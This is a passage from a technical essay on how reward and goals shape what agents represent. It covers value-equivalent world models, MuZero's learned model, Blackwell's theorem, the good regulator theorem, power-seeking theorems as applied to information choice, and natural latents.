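An agent can discard less if it still has to work out what to do. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that an agent can plan with any of these groupings except the coarsest and still find a policy that is optimal in the full world. Suppose the game also has a corridor where the red button leads to room 4 and the green one to room 5. An agent that has merged those two rooms will act correctly in either, but in the corridor it can't work out that one is worth 9 and the other 2. Learning Q-values by trial and error can fail in the same way with the coarsest grouping.

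Their example was a grid world whose states also included a colour and a counter, both of which the agent could change for a penalty. The penalty for changing the colour depended on the current colour, while the penalty for changing the counter was always the same. The agent needed its position and the colour, but not the counter, to preserve the optimal Q-values. It needed only its position to preserve the best action and its value, and the horizontal coordinate was enough to preserve the best action alone.

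On Harwood's board, the strictest grouping barely distinguishes A from B. If two boards differ in one pixel, either agent can move to that pixel and flip it, gaining a point on one board and losing a point on the other, so neither agent can merge the two boards. The agents differ when they only have to preserve the best action. Each then needs at most five groups of states, one for each action, and A and B sort the boards into these groups differently. The goal-relative view therefore gets its strongest support here from the coarsest grouping, which an agent can least rely on while it is still learning.

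All these groupings require exact matches, which are rare where situations nearly always differ slightly. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore studied groupings of states that are only approximately equivalent.

### World models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a similar approach to whole world models. They start from the calculation that planning programs repeat to find out how good a policy is. A *value function* v assigns a number to each state, and a *Bellman update* for policy π turns it into a new one:

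T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. The result is the reward the agent expects from one step plus the discounted value it expects from the next state. Two world models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V, even if they differ in other ways.

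Suppose eight rooms form a ring. The agent earns 1 point for its first action in the goal room, and the game then ends. Under the best policy, the goal room is worth 1, its two neighbours 0.9 and the next two rooms 0.81. A west room and an east room are each three steps from the goal and worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The hall that joins them, opposite the goal, is worth 0.6561.

Suppose a world model swaps the west and east rooms, so that it predicts the east room whenever a move leads to the west room, and vice versa. The Bellman update uses only the value of the predicted room, which is 0.729 for both rooms. The swapped model is therefore value equivalent to the true one for every policy and this value function. An agent that checks where it is after each move can plan with the swapped model and still take the shortest route. But if it planned its whole route from the hall and followed it without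 checking where it was, it would turn round in the first room, go back through the hall and stop two steps short of the goal.

*Value equivalence* is still in use. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, treats two internal states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for it. The ring shows why an agent may need more than the value to act. The west and east rooms have the same value, but the agent has to leave them in opposite directions.

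Adding policies or value functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and the true model always stays in the set. Suppose a second reward is given for reaching the west room instead. Under this reward, the west room is worth 1 and the east room, two steps away, is worth 0.81. The true value of moving from the hall to the west room is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the swapped model gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the second reward rules that model out.

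Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the set shrinks. If the rewards are known and the sets contain m independent policies and k independent value functions, the number of dimensions along which an acceptable transition rule can still vary is at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With eight states, two actions and two policies that between them try both actions everywhere, the limit is 128 − 16k. Eight independent value functions therefore leave only the true rule. A value function that is a weighted sum of ones already in the set rules out nothing new.

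### When the learner cannot model everything

A learner with enough data and memory could store the true model and satisfy every requirement. Most learners have to leave something out, and Grimm and colleagues argue that such learners should use their limited capacity for what they need to plan. The usual alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, regardless of reward.

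They prove that maximum likelihood can miss a perfect value-equivalent model even when the learner can represent one. In a numerical version of their proof, an action leaves the agent where it is 50% of the time, takes it to a red room 40% of the time and takes it to a blue room 10% of the time. The learner's model has one adjustable number, the chance of staying, and splits the remainder evenly between the red and blue rooms. Maximum likelihood sets the chance of staying to 50%, which gives each room 25%. A value-equivalent learner sets it to 20% if only the red room has value, which gives that room the correct 40%, and to 80% if only the blue room has value, which gives that room the correct 10%.

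This is the clearest mathematical form of the goal-relative view. Two learners have the same world, data and capacity and differ only in what they value, yet one learns that it will probably move and the other that it will probably stay. If both were trained by maximum likelihood, they would agree whatever they valued.

Grimm and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally. They collected transitions with a random policy, fitted a model by value equivalence or maximum likelihood, computed a policy from the model and measured how much reward that policy earned in the real environment. The environments were a grid world of four connected rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and a cart balancing a pole. To limit the models' capacity, they restricted the rank of the transition matrix, which forces all predictions through a small number of intermediate quantities. In the four rooms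 and the catching game, the models had to match the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models did better in every comparison, especially under the tightest limits. They also largely outperformed the maximum-likelihood models on catching and pole-balancing when the value functions were sampled from those the agent could represent.

These experiments show that a goal-relative model can be the better use of limited capacity. However, the researchers chose the training objective to produce such models, so the results don't show that other learners will develop them. A related method, value-aware model learning, is also designed to produce goal-relative models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the method's training objective doesn't penalize errors about features that are irrelevant to every value function in the chosen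 set.

### Correct values for every policy

The set of value-equivalent models shrinks to the true model only if V contains enough different value functions, and a single reward may never produce that many. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore required only that a model give the right value for each policy in a chosen set. Even if the set contains all policies, many models usually meet this requirement, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real world.

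This condition is stricter than matching the best policy's values, and it rules out the swapped rooms. Consider the policy that always moves in the direction that leads from the hall through the west room to the goal. The hall is worth 0.6561 under this policy in the real ring. In the swapped model, the same policy leads back and forth between the hall and the east room forever, so the hall is worth nothing.

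An agent that can judge every policy correctly for its own reward may still be wrong in other ways about how the world moves. In a grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues randomly drew a model that gave every policy its correct value, and followed the best policy inside it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. These errors had to balance out for the values to stay correct. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model can assign any behaviour to a feature that never affects the values of the chosen policies, such as the background of an image.

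### What MuZero learns

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. It matched the strongest earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without using a simulator of the rules to plan, and it set records on Atari video games. It has three networks. The first turns the current observation into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third predicts each internal state's value and which actions are promising. MuZero chooses a move by searching through many sequences of actions in this learned model.

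During training, MuZero runs its model forward through the actions from a stretch of real play. The predicted rewards are then corrected towards the real ones, the predicted action choices towards the results of the search, and the predicted values towards the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. The model is not trained to predict the next image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a model can be good for decisions even if it reconstructs pixels badly, and that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses something that affects reward.

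MuZero's training fits the theory only in part. Grimm and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that reducing MuZero's training error also brings it closer to proper value equivalence, but only for the policy it currently follows. Adding the value functions of past policies to its training improved its median score across 57 Atari games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the errors in MuZero's model. The researchers trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each model predicted with the real ones. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even when it was evaluating the agent's own policy. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose.

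To test whether the model could support planning on its own, He and colleagues removed the learned preferences that normally guide MuZero's search and replaced its value estimates with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In pole-balancing, it did much worse than a search with the true rules. They conclude that MuZero's model is not truly value equivalent, and that the learned preferences help by keeping the search where the model is accurate. The theory allows harmless omissions, but this model gives wrong values for unfamiliar behaviour, so its content depends on what the agent has done as well as on its reward.

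In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game. For familiar positions in Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the decoded stones were accurate. In the Atari games, the ball was sometimes missing from Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead, and the displayed scores tended to blur.

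MuZero's behaviour in Gomoku fits value equivalence well. Its search sometimes continued past the end of the game, and in one example White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end, even though the model was simulating moves that the rules forbid.

The missing ball is harder to explain as irrelevant detail, because a Breakout player has to hit it. The ball covers few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out without losing much overall accuracy, even if the internal state contains its position. Training the decoder also changes the internal states and may add details that an ordinary MuZero would discard. The decoded pictures are therefore weak evidence about what the reward alone makes MuZero keep, but they help explain why it can play well with an imperfect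 model. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled when the search averaged many predictions, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

### Whether training discards what it could

The theorems establish what a learner can ignore without losing reward, but not that training will make it ignore those things. The true model is value equivalent to itself, so a network with spare capacity can keep details that don't affect reward, such as the picture on the wall.

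Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this with images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and a much more conspicuous distraction. A simple probe could read the four quantities from the images with an R² (the share of their variation that it predicted) of about 0.85. Vakalis trained a world model to reconstruct the images and also to predict a value that depended on one combination of the four quantities. A probe of the model's internal state reached an R² of only 0.10. When the model had to predict all four quantities, the R² was 0.765. As the number of independent targets rose from one to four, each added target made exactly one more quantity recoverable.

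The first result depended on the distraction dominating the images, so it supports the goal-relative view less strongly than it appears to. In conditions where the quantities were visible enough in every frame, learning to reconstruct the images was enough to put those quantities into the internal state, whatever the reward. Vakalis also notes that a single reward is not always so limited, because a non-linear reward can depend on several quantities in different ways. Training on prediction can also leave quantities out. In a separate environment, a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence failed to track a quantity that accounted for only about 0.3% of its training error.

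Even with the reward fixed, the learning method affects what a network emphasises. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on a maze with six successive two-way choices. One used DQN, which learns Q-values, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly. The networks had the same design up to their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

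The researchers then measured how similarly each network responded to different positions. DQN responded similarly to positions that play the same role in the maze, such as the west and east rooms in the ring, which match when clockwise and anticlockwise are swapped. PPO responded similarly to positions with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also played the same role, so overlap between the two groupings could not explain PPO's pattern. A third method, which learns values like DQN but gathers data like PPO, showed the same pattern as DQN.

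Like CKA, this comparison reflects which differences are prominent rather than which ones a probe could recover. The two learners here had the same maze and the same reward but did not emphasise the same differences.

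## Which information many different goals make worth keeping

Each learner so far has had a single reward. The shared-subgoal argument covers many rewards at once, so it depends on which information is worth keeping for all or most of them. The October 2023 post *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* reduces this question to a small problem. The world is in one of a finite number of states. An agent sees the state x but can pass on only one of k signals, and must then choose an action based on the signal alone. A utility function U, which serves as the reward, scores each combination of state and action.

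The rule φ that assigns signals to states is an *information structure*. Its value for a goal U is the average score of an agent that makes the best possible use of the signals:

U(φ) = max E[U(x, π(φ(x)))]

where the maximum runs over policies π. The names of the signals make no difference, so a rule without randomness just sorts the states into k groups. For any single goal, some fixed sorting does at least as well as any random rule. The choice of groups matters only when there are fewer signals than states and fewer signals than actions, because otherwise the agent can always take the best action. Within those limits, every sorting into k groups is the best one for some goal. To construct that goal, give each group its own action and pay a point for taking the action that belongs to the state's group.

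### What every goal prefers

Statisticians have studied the same problem since about 1950, because an experiment also turns the state of the world into a signal. Their main result is *Blackwell's theorem*. An information structure φ is at least as good as φ′ for every set of actions and every utility function exactly when someone who receives φ's signal could produce φ′'s signal by adding noise to it. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities γ such that, for every state x,

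P(φ′ = m′ | x) = Σ γ(m′ | m) · P(φ = m | x)

where the sum runs over φ's signals m. Suppose one sensor correctly reports whether it is raining 90% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. If the owner of the better sensor reverses its report at random one time in eight, the result is right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. No goal can therefore favour the worse sensor. Merging signals also counts as adding noise.

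Half of the proof is easy. If φ′ is a noisier version of φ, an agent with φ can add the noise and then act as an agent with φ′ would.

For the other half, suppose no amount of noise turns φ into φ′. Consider a task in which each action is to announce one of φ′'s signals. An agent with φ′ can announce the signal it receives. An agent with φ cannot reproduce this behaviour, since doing so would turn φ into φ′. The behaviours open to an agent with φ, each written as a list of probabilities, form a closed region without dents, because the agent can mix any two behaviours by tossing a coin. The behaviour it cannot reproduce is a point outside this region, so a flat surface separates the two. The slope of that surface gives a number for every combination of state and action, and these numbers define a utility function for which an agent with φ′ does better than one with φ.

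Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half of the theorem in general and the other half for worlds with only two states, leaving open whether that half held for more states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the full result for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) strengthens the theorem slightly by varying only the utility function and keeping the list of actions and the prior probabilities fixed.

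For rules without randomness, the theorem means that one grouping is at least as good as another for every goal only if it makes every distinction the other makes. On Harwood's pixel board, sorting the cursor's positions into top rim, top inner, bottom rim and bottom inner is at least as good for any goal as sorting them into top and bottom halves, or into rim and inner square.

But two different groupings with the same number of groups can never be related this way, because splitting any group would increase the number. So none of the 34 billion ways to sort the 36 positions into two groups is better than another for all goals.

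Keeping more information is not enough either. The cursor's row carries 2.6 bits of information, while whether the cursor is on the rim or in the inner square carries only 0.99. Yet an agent that knows only the row, and makes the best guess each time, can correctly tell whether the cursor is on the rim for only 28 of the 36 positions, or 78%.

This counts against any version of the natural abstraction hypothesis that allows every conceivable goal. To get more agreement, we can either limit what the goals can be about or ask what most goals prefer instead of what all of them prefer.

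### Storing enough for a goal not yet known

The first kind of limit comes from work on regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep a system steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must mirror the system it controls. Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their proof shows only that such a regulator's output is a fixed function of the system's state. A device that copies its input straight to its output would meet this condition, however complicated the system.

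In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani also finds this notion of a model far too permissive. He argues that a real model must make predictions that represent the system's variables in a form the agent can use. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that such theorems describe only behaviour and leave the agent's internal structure open. Harwood's lookup table and short program differ in that internal structure.

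Wentworth's repair, the *Gooder Regulator theorem*, concerns what an agent has to store. The agent first receives observations and stores part of their information in memory. A second input then determines which game it will play, and the agent uses its memory and that input to choose an action. The score in every game depends on the state of some system, such as the weather or an engine, and not directly on the observations.

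Wentworth calls a set of games *sufficiently rich* if, whenever two observations imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best play differs in at least one game. He proves that if an agent plays every game in such a set as well as possible while storing as little as possible, it will have the same memory after two observations exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the system's states.

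The proof has two steps. First, if two observations imply the same probabilities, the best play after each is the same in every game, so an agent with minimal memory has no reason to distinguish them. Second, if they imply different probabilities, the best play differs in at least one game, and the agent has to distinguish them because it doesn't yet know whether it will face that game.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random. The "heads coin" lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the "tails coin" one-third of the time. The agent sees three tosses of the chosen coin, stores a signal, and then learns which of three games it will play. In the first game, it must name the coin. In the second, it can bet on the heads coin, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 4 if it is wrong, or decline to bet. The third game offers the same choice for the tails coin.

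| Heads in three tosses | Chance that it is the heads coin | Name the coin | Bet on the heads coin? | Bet on the tails coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | tails coin | no | yes |
| 1 | 33% | tails coin | no | no |
| 2 | 67% | heads coin | no | no |
| 3 | 89% | heads coin | yes | no |

An agent that plays only one of the games needs just two signals, but an agent that may face any of the three needs four, because any two rows of the table differ in at least one game. It should store the number of heads and can forget their order. Adding more games about the coin would not change this. The agent is like Wentworth's player who doesn't yet know the win condition.

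Limiting the goals to one system also makes some information structures equivalent. For example, an agent could remember only the first toss of a coin or only the last. If goals could be about the tosses themselves, Blackwell's theorem would rank neither memory above the other. For goals about the coin, the two memories are equally good, because each toss is equally strong evidence about it.

*Natural Abstraction* corrects Wentworth's conclusion that the memory must contain the probabilities themselves. The memory only needs to show which observations belong together. If the coins landed heads 90% and 10% of the time, and the set of games were rich enough, the agent would still store the number of heads, but three heads would favour the heads coin by 729 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. The agent needs the right odds to play well, but they can be a fixed part of its policy. A researcher who compared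 only the memories of agents trained on the two pairs of coins could therefore find a perfect match and miss the difference in odds.

The theorem fits the prediction that agents converge when they have a broad range of tasks, but it applies to a single agent with many goals. Agents A and B on the pixel board have one goal each, so the theorem doesn't require either to keep more information than it needs for its own reward. The theorem also takes the relevant system as given, so two agents that each have a rich set of games, one about the weather and the other about share prices, may have little in common.

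The agreement also disappears when memory is too small. Suppose each of three agents plays one of the coin games and has only two signals. The agent that names the coin will separate 0 or 1 heads from 2 or 3. The agent that may bet on the heads coin will separate 3 heads from everything else, and the agent that may bet on the tails coin will separate 0 heads from everything else.

Longer runs of tosses make this much worse. After 19 tosses there are 20 possible counts of heads, and there are 92,378 ways to divide them into ten consecutive ranges. Ten signals can mark only nine of the 19 boundaries between neighbouring counts, and a goal can make any of those boundaries important, so each division is the best use of ten signals for some goal. The same signals are best for every goal only when each count has its own signal, because the agent then discards nothing relevant. But the natural abstraction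 hypothesis is meant to cover summaries that leave out relevant information, since no real agent can store everything that might matter.

### Agreement that changes with the size of memory

The same real compression can serve different goals if the goals have more in common than a subject. In the last version of the problem in *Natural Abstraction*, the agents share a world, meaning a rule that turns each state and action into an outcome, and their utility functions depend only on the outcome.

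Its main example has a feature with four values and an unrelated feature with five. It is like a dispenser that holds ten different goods and has two keypads. Each morning the first keypad gets one of four codes and the second gets one of five, all equally likely. The agent sees both codes, carries one signal to the dispenser, enters a code on one keypad and chooses a good. The right code works 99% of the time on the first keypad and always on the second, and a wrong code produces nothing.

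With four signals, the agent can report the first keypad's code exactly and succeed 99% of the time. If it used them for the second keypad instead, it could report only four of the five codes and would succeed 80% of the time. With five signals, it can report the second keypad's code exactly and always succeed. If it kept four signals for the first keypad and used the fifth for one of the second keypad's codes, it would succeed 99.2% of the time.

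These figures are the same whether the agent wants tea or batteries. Any agent that prefers some good to nothing would choose the first code with four signals and the second with five.

At a fixed memory size, this is what the shared-subgoal argument requires. All the agents have to open the dispenser, so they keep the same information even though they want different things. The step that Cheng could not justify holds exactly in this world.

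But the information that agents with different goals agree on depends on how much they can store. The two codes are unrelated, so an agent with five signals keeps none of the information that an agent with four signals keeps. A probe trained to read the first keypad's code from the larger agent's memory would be right one time in four, no better than guessing. Neither agent has the other's concept, even though both want the same good and the smaller agent is almost as successful. The example extends to chains of any length, in which each increase in memory makes agents with any of the goals switch to a feature unrelated to all the earlier ones.

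So a more capable agent may drop distinctions that a simpler agent keeps, rather than only adding finer ones. This can happen even with a single goal. Suppose a state has a two-valued feature and a three-valued one. Naming the first correctly earns 8 points, naming the second correctly earns 21, any wrong answer loses 1,000, and passing earns nothing. With one signal, the agent should pass. With two, it should report the first feature and earn 8, because using one signal for a single value of the second feature and passing otherwise would earn only 7 on average. With three, it should drop the first feature and report the second, earning 21. The second signal adds 8 points and the third adds 13, so a later signal can add more than an earlier one.

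This matters for anyone who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI system, because AI systems and people differ greatly in memory and speed. Even if we proved that all human-sized agents converge on the same concepts, and that all much larger agents do too, we still wouldn't know whether the two groups share the same concepts. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts this kind of fragility.

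Other worlds fit the hypothesis better. In one, a daily special, chosen at random from the ten goods, replaces the five-code keypad. The four-code keypad works as before, but an agent that knows its code can now also order the special with no risk of failure. With four signals, reporting the code is again best for every goal and gives a success rate of 99%.

With five signals, agents with different goals use the extra signal differently. An agent that wants tea will use it to mark days when tea is the special and the code has one particular value, and an agent that wants batteries will do the same for batteries. But this raises the success rate only to 99.025%, and no amount of memory can raise it above 99.1%. If extra signals carry more than a small penalty, all the agents will stop at four. Any that use more will still keep the code and add to it. *Natural Abstraction* identifies this as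 the pattern that useful natural abstractions would need.

Each of these worlds was built to behave as it does, so they show only that such behavior is possible. *Natural Abstraction* suggests that ordinary conditions might make it unusual for concepts at different sizes to be unrelated, but it does not prove this.

Wentworth replies that an agent may be able to use a summary much too large for it to store, which would weaken the link between memory and concepts. For example, the distribution of DNA sequences in a species of tree accounts for much of what its individual trees have in common. People can recognise this and reason about it without holding the distribution in their heads. *Natural Abstraction* calls this reply intuitively compelling but asks what happens when a concept is so complicated that the agent cannot store even a pointer to it.

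The dispenser suggests another limit. A pointer to the second keypad's code would be enough if the agent could look the code up later, but it doesn't help an agent that can use only what it stored in the morning.

### What most goals prefer

Few agents will have the strange utility functions that Blackwell's proof constructs, so it may be enough that most goals agree on which information structure is better. But comparing structures by what is better for most goals can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally common goals. One ranks information structures P, Q and R in that order, another ranks them Q, R, P, and the last ranks them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q for two of the three goals, Q beats R for two, and R beats P for two. *Natural Abstraction* reports such cycles even when the distribution of goals treats all outcomes alike. It therefore compares information structures by their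 average value over all goals, or by how often each is the best one available, because neither measure can produce a cycle.

Suppose two cabinets have codes that change every day and are too long to guess, and an agent can remember only one code. The left-hand cabinet holds two goods and the right-hand cabinet holds four. Neither code is better for every goal, but if all rankings of the six goods are equally likely, the agent's favourite will be in the right-hand cabinet two times out of three.

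For any goal that makes the left code better, we can swap its scores for the two left-hand goods with its scores for two of the right-hand goods. This produces an equally likely goal that makes the right code better. The right cabinet contains two separate pairs to swap with, so twice as many goals make the right code better as the left.

*Natural Abstraction* proves this for information structures in general. Suppose that everything an agent can bring about with φ′ has, after a renaming of outcomes, k separate copies among the things it can bring about with φ. Then, for any distribution of goals that such renamings leave unchanged, the probability that φ is among the best choices and φ′ is not is at least k times the probability of the reverse. This comparison excludes goals for which both are among the best choices or neither is, so if most goals were of this kind, the preference for φ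 could be strong among the rest but still rare overall.

The method comes from theorems about *power-seeking*. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of a fork where the possibilities on the right include a copy of those on the left, so more reward functions make it optimal to go right than left.

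One can treat choosing what to remember as the first move in such a problem and choosing an action as the second. An agent that remembers the right-hand cabinet's code has more options, and in this sense more power. *Natural Abstraction* concludes that a shared preference for certain information is a special case of instrumental convergence.

This proves part of the shared-subgoal argument, but the conclusion is weak. If some information gives more control over outcomes than the rest, it is worth keeping for more goals. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires most agents to settle on a small, discrete set of concepts, and *Natural Abstraction* proves nothing that strong. The states in its model also have no parts, distances or history, although Wentworth's main reason for expecting natural concepts is that only a small summary of a system matters far away. The paper also assumes that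 agents choose perfectly and that choosing takes no computation.

The result also depends on treating all outcomes alike. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends this assumption as a way to represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, so they should consider any assignment of utilities as likely as one with the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes.

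However, Tarsney proves that this doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose the right-hand cabinet jams 30% of the time. If the value of each good is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and getting nothing is worth 0, the left code is worth 0.67 on average and the right code 0.56. If each agent instead wants only one randomly chosen good, the left code is worth 0.33 and the right code 0.47. Both distributions treat all six goods alike, but the more valuable code is different in each. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power. The equivalent here would be information that lets an agent bring about almost any outcome.

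The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If one of the two goods in the left cabinet is apples, and we count five varieties of apple as separate outcomes, that cabinet holds six outcomes and the right one still holds four. The left code is then better for 60% of rankings, although nothing in the cabinets has changed. To apply the theorem, we therefore have to decide first how to group outcomes, which is the kind of choice a theory of natural concepts is supposed to explain.

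Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that people who build AI systems don't choose goals at random. The relevant goals are the ones their design choices are likely to produce, but a count of every possible rearrangement of rewards includes a vast number that nobody would choose. If nine in ten agents were built to fetch goods from the left cabinet, nine in ten would remember the left code. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the power-seeking theorems, but notes that under symmetry assumptions they cover most but not all reward functions. It adds that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

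Thorstad's objection targets predictions that AI systems will seek power, but it also applies to shared concepts. Designers who want similar things will produce agents with similar goals, and these agents may agree on what to remember far more often than the theorem guarantees. But such agreement would not favour any of the views, since they all predict that agents with shared goals will share concepts.

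## When one predictor's concepts can be translated into another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns the idea that only a small summary of a system matters far away into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. The theorem does not involve reward. Each agent observes a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and uses their own hidden variable to explain how the parts are related. The agents assign the same probability to everything they might observe, but as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed, two models can make the same predictions and have completely different contents. The theorem addresses when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

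### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose between red-backed and blue-backed cards, then draws one card from each of two packs of that colour. X₁ is the first card, back and face, and X₂ is the second. A hidden variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work it out, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

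Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The colour of the backs is one, because either card shows it and, once we know it, seeing the first card doesn't help us predict the second. The suit of the first card fails redundancy, because the second card doesn't reveal it. A variable that never changes passes redundancy trivially but fails mediation, because it doesn't explain why the backs match.

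For the theorem to apply, Bob's variable only has to satisfy mediation. He might use the colour of the backs together with the suit of the first card. This choice is clumsy, but it still makes the cards independent, and anyone who knows it also knows the colour.

### The theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever variable Bob uses. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. Alice's variable can be computed from either, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

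If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the same argument applies in the other direction, so the two variables determine each other and differ only in the names of their values.

The conditions are also the most general ones that give this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since once either is fixed it can no longer vary with the other. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and of X₂, each on its own, which is the redundancy condition. The proof assumes that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. Without that assumption, she could get the guarantee with a variable that never changes.

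Real variables seldom meet either condition exactly, so the theorem has a version that allows for errors. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error for each part is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only that part. The uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's, is at most the sum of his variable's mediation error and her variable's two redundancy errors.

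### Two runs of a biased coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin in two runs of 1,000 flips each. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each run gives a close estimate of the bias. If the true bias is near 0.5, the share of heads in a run will usually be within about 0.03 of it.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The side that comes up more often in the first run nearly always does so in the second run too, except when the bias is close to 50%. On average, knowing the second run leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first run's majority side. By the theorem, the bias must then determine that side almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell limit the remaining uncertainty to 0.12 bits by counting the larger redundancy error twice. The first run determines its own majority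 side exactly, so its error is zero, and counting the two errors separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

The majority side is easy to recover but is a poor natural latent, because it explains little of what the runs have in common. Knowing one run reduces the uncertainty about the other by about 3.9 bits, and the majority accounts for less than one of them. More detailed variables explain more but are harder to recover from a single run:

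| Hidden variable | Information the first run adds about it once the second is known | Shared information it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side in the first run | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads in the first run, sorted into ten equal ranges | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact bias of the coin | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |

The half bit in the last row does not shrink with longer runs. As *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains, adding a second run of equal length doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which is always worth half a bit. But the shared information grows with longer runs, reaching about 8.9 bits with a million flips in each, so the half bit becomes small by comparison.

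The same post derives a rule that connects the columns for any pair of observations:

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

Here r₁ and r₂ are the information about Λ that each part adds to the other, m is the shared information that Λ leaves unexplained, and I is the information one thing carries about another. For the exact bias, the two runs together carry 4.9 bits about Λ and share 3.9, so r₁ and r₂ add up to 1 bit.

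These figures measure redundancy more leniently than the theorem does. The exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, and a finite run can't determine them all, so the strict version of redundancy fails. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good natural latent exists in the lenient sense, one about as good exists in the strict sense. They announced a proof in 2025 but found a mistake they couldn't fix, and a new proof followed a year later.

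### When no natural latent exists

A little noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two still share 0.955 bits, but no variable that varies can be determined with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible. A label that can be computed from either result must be the same for heads–heads and heads–tails, since X₁ is the same, and the same for heads–tails and tails–tails, since X₂ is the same. Tails–heads must also have that label, since it shares X₁ with tails–tails, so the label never changes.

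With so little noise, the theorem's error version still works, because the first toss leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the second. More noise can make translation much less accurate. Suppose two sensors report whether a valve is open, each reports "open" half the time, and they disagree 10% of the time. Alice takes the first sensor's report as her hidden variable, and Bob takes the second's. Both choices satisfy mediation and both agents make identical predictions, yet each variable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, almost half of the one bit it contains. The simplest variable that fully explains the agreement is a hidden valve state that each sensor misreports about 5% of the time. It contains 0.87 bits of information about the two reports, although they share only 0.53 bits, and neither sensor's report fully determines it.

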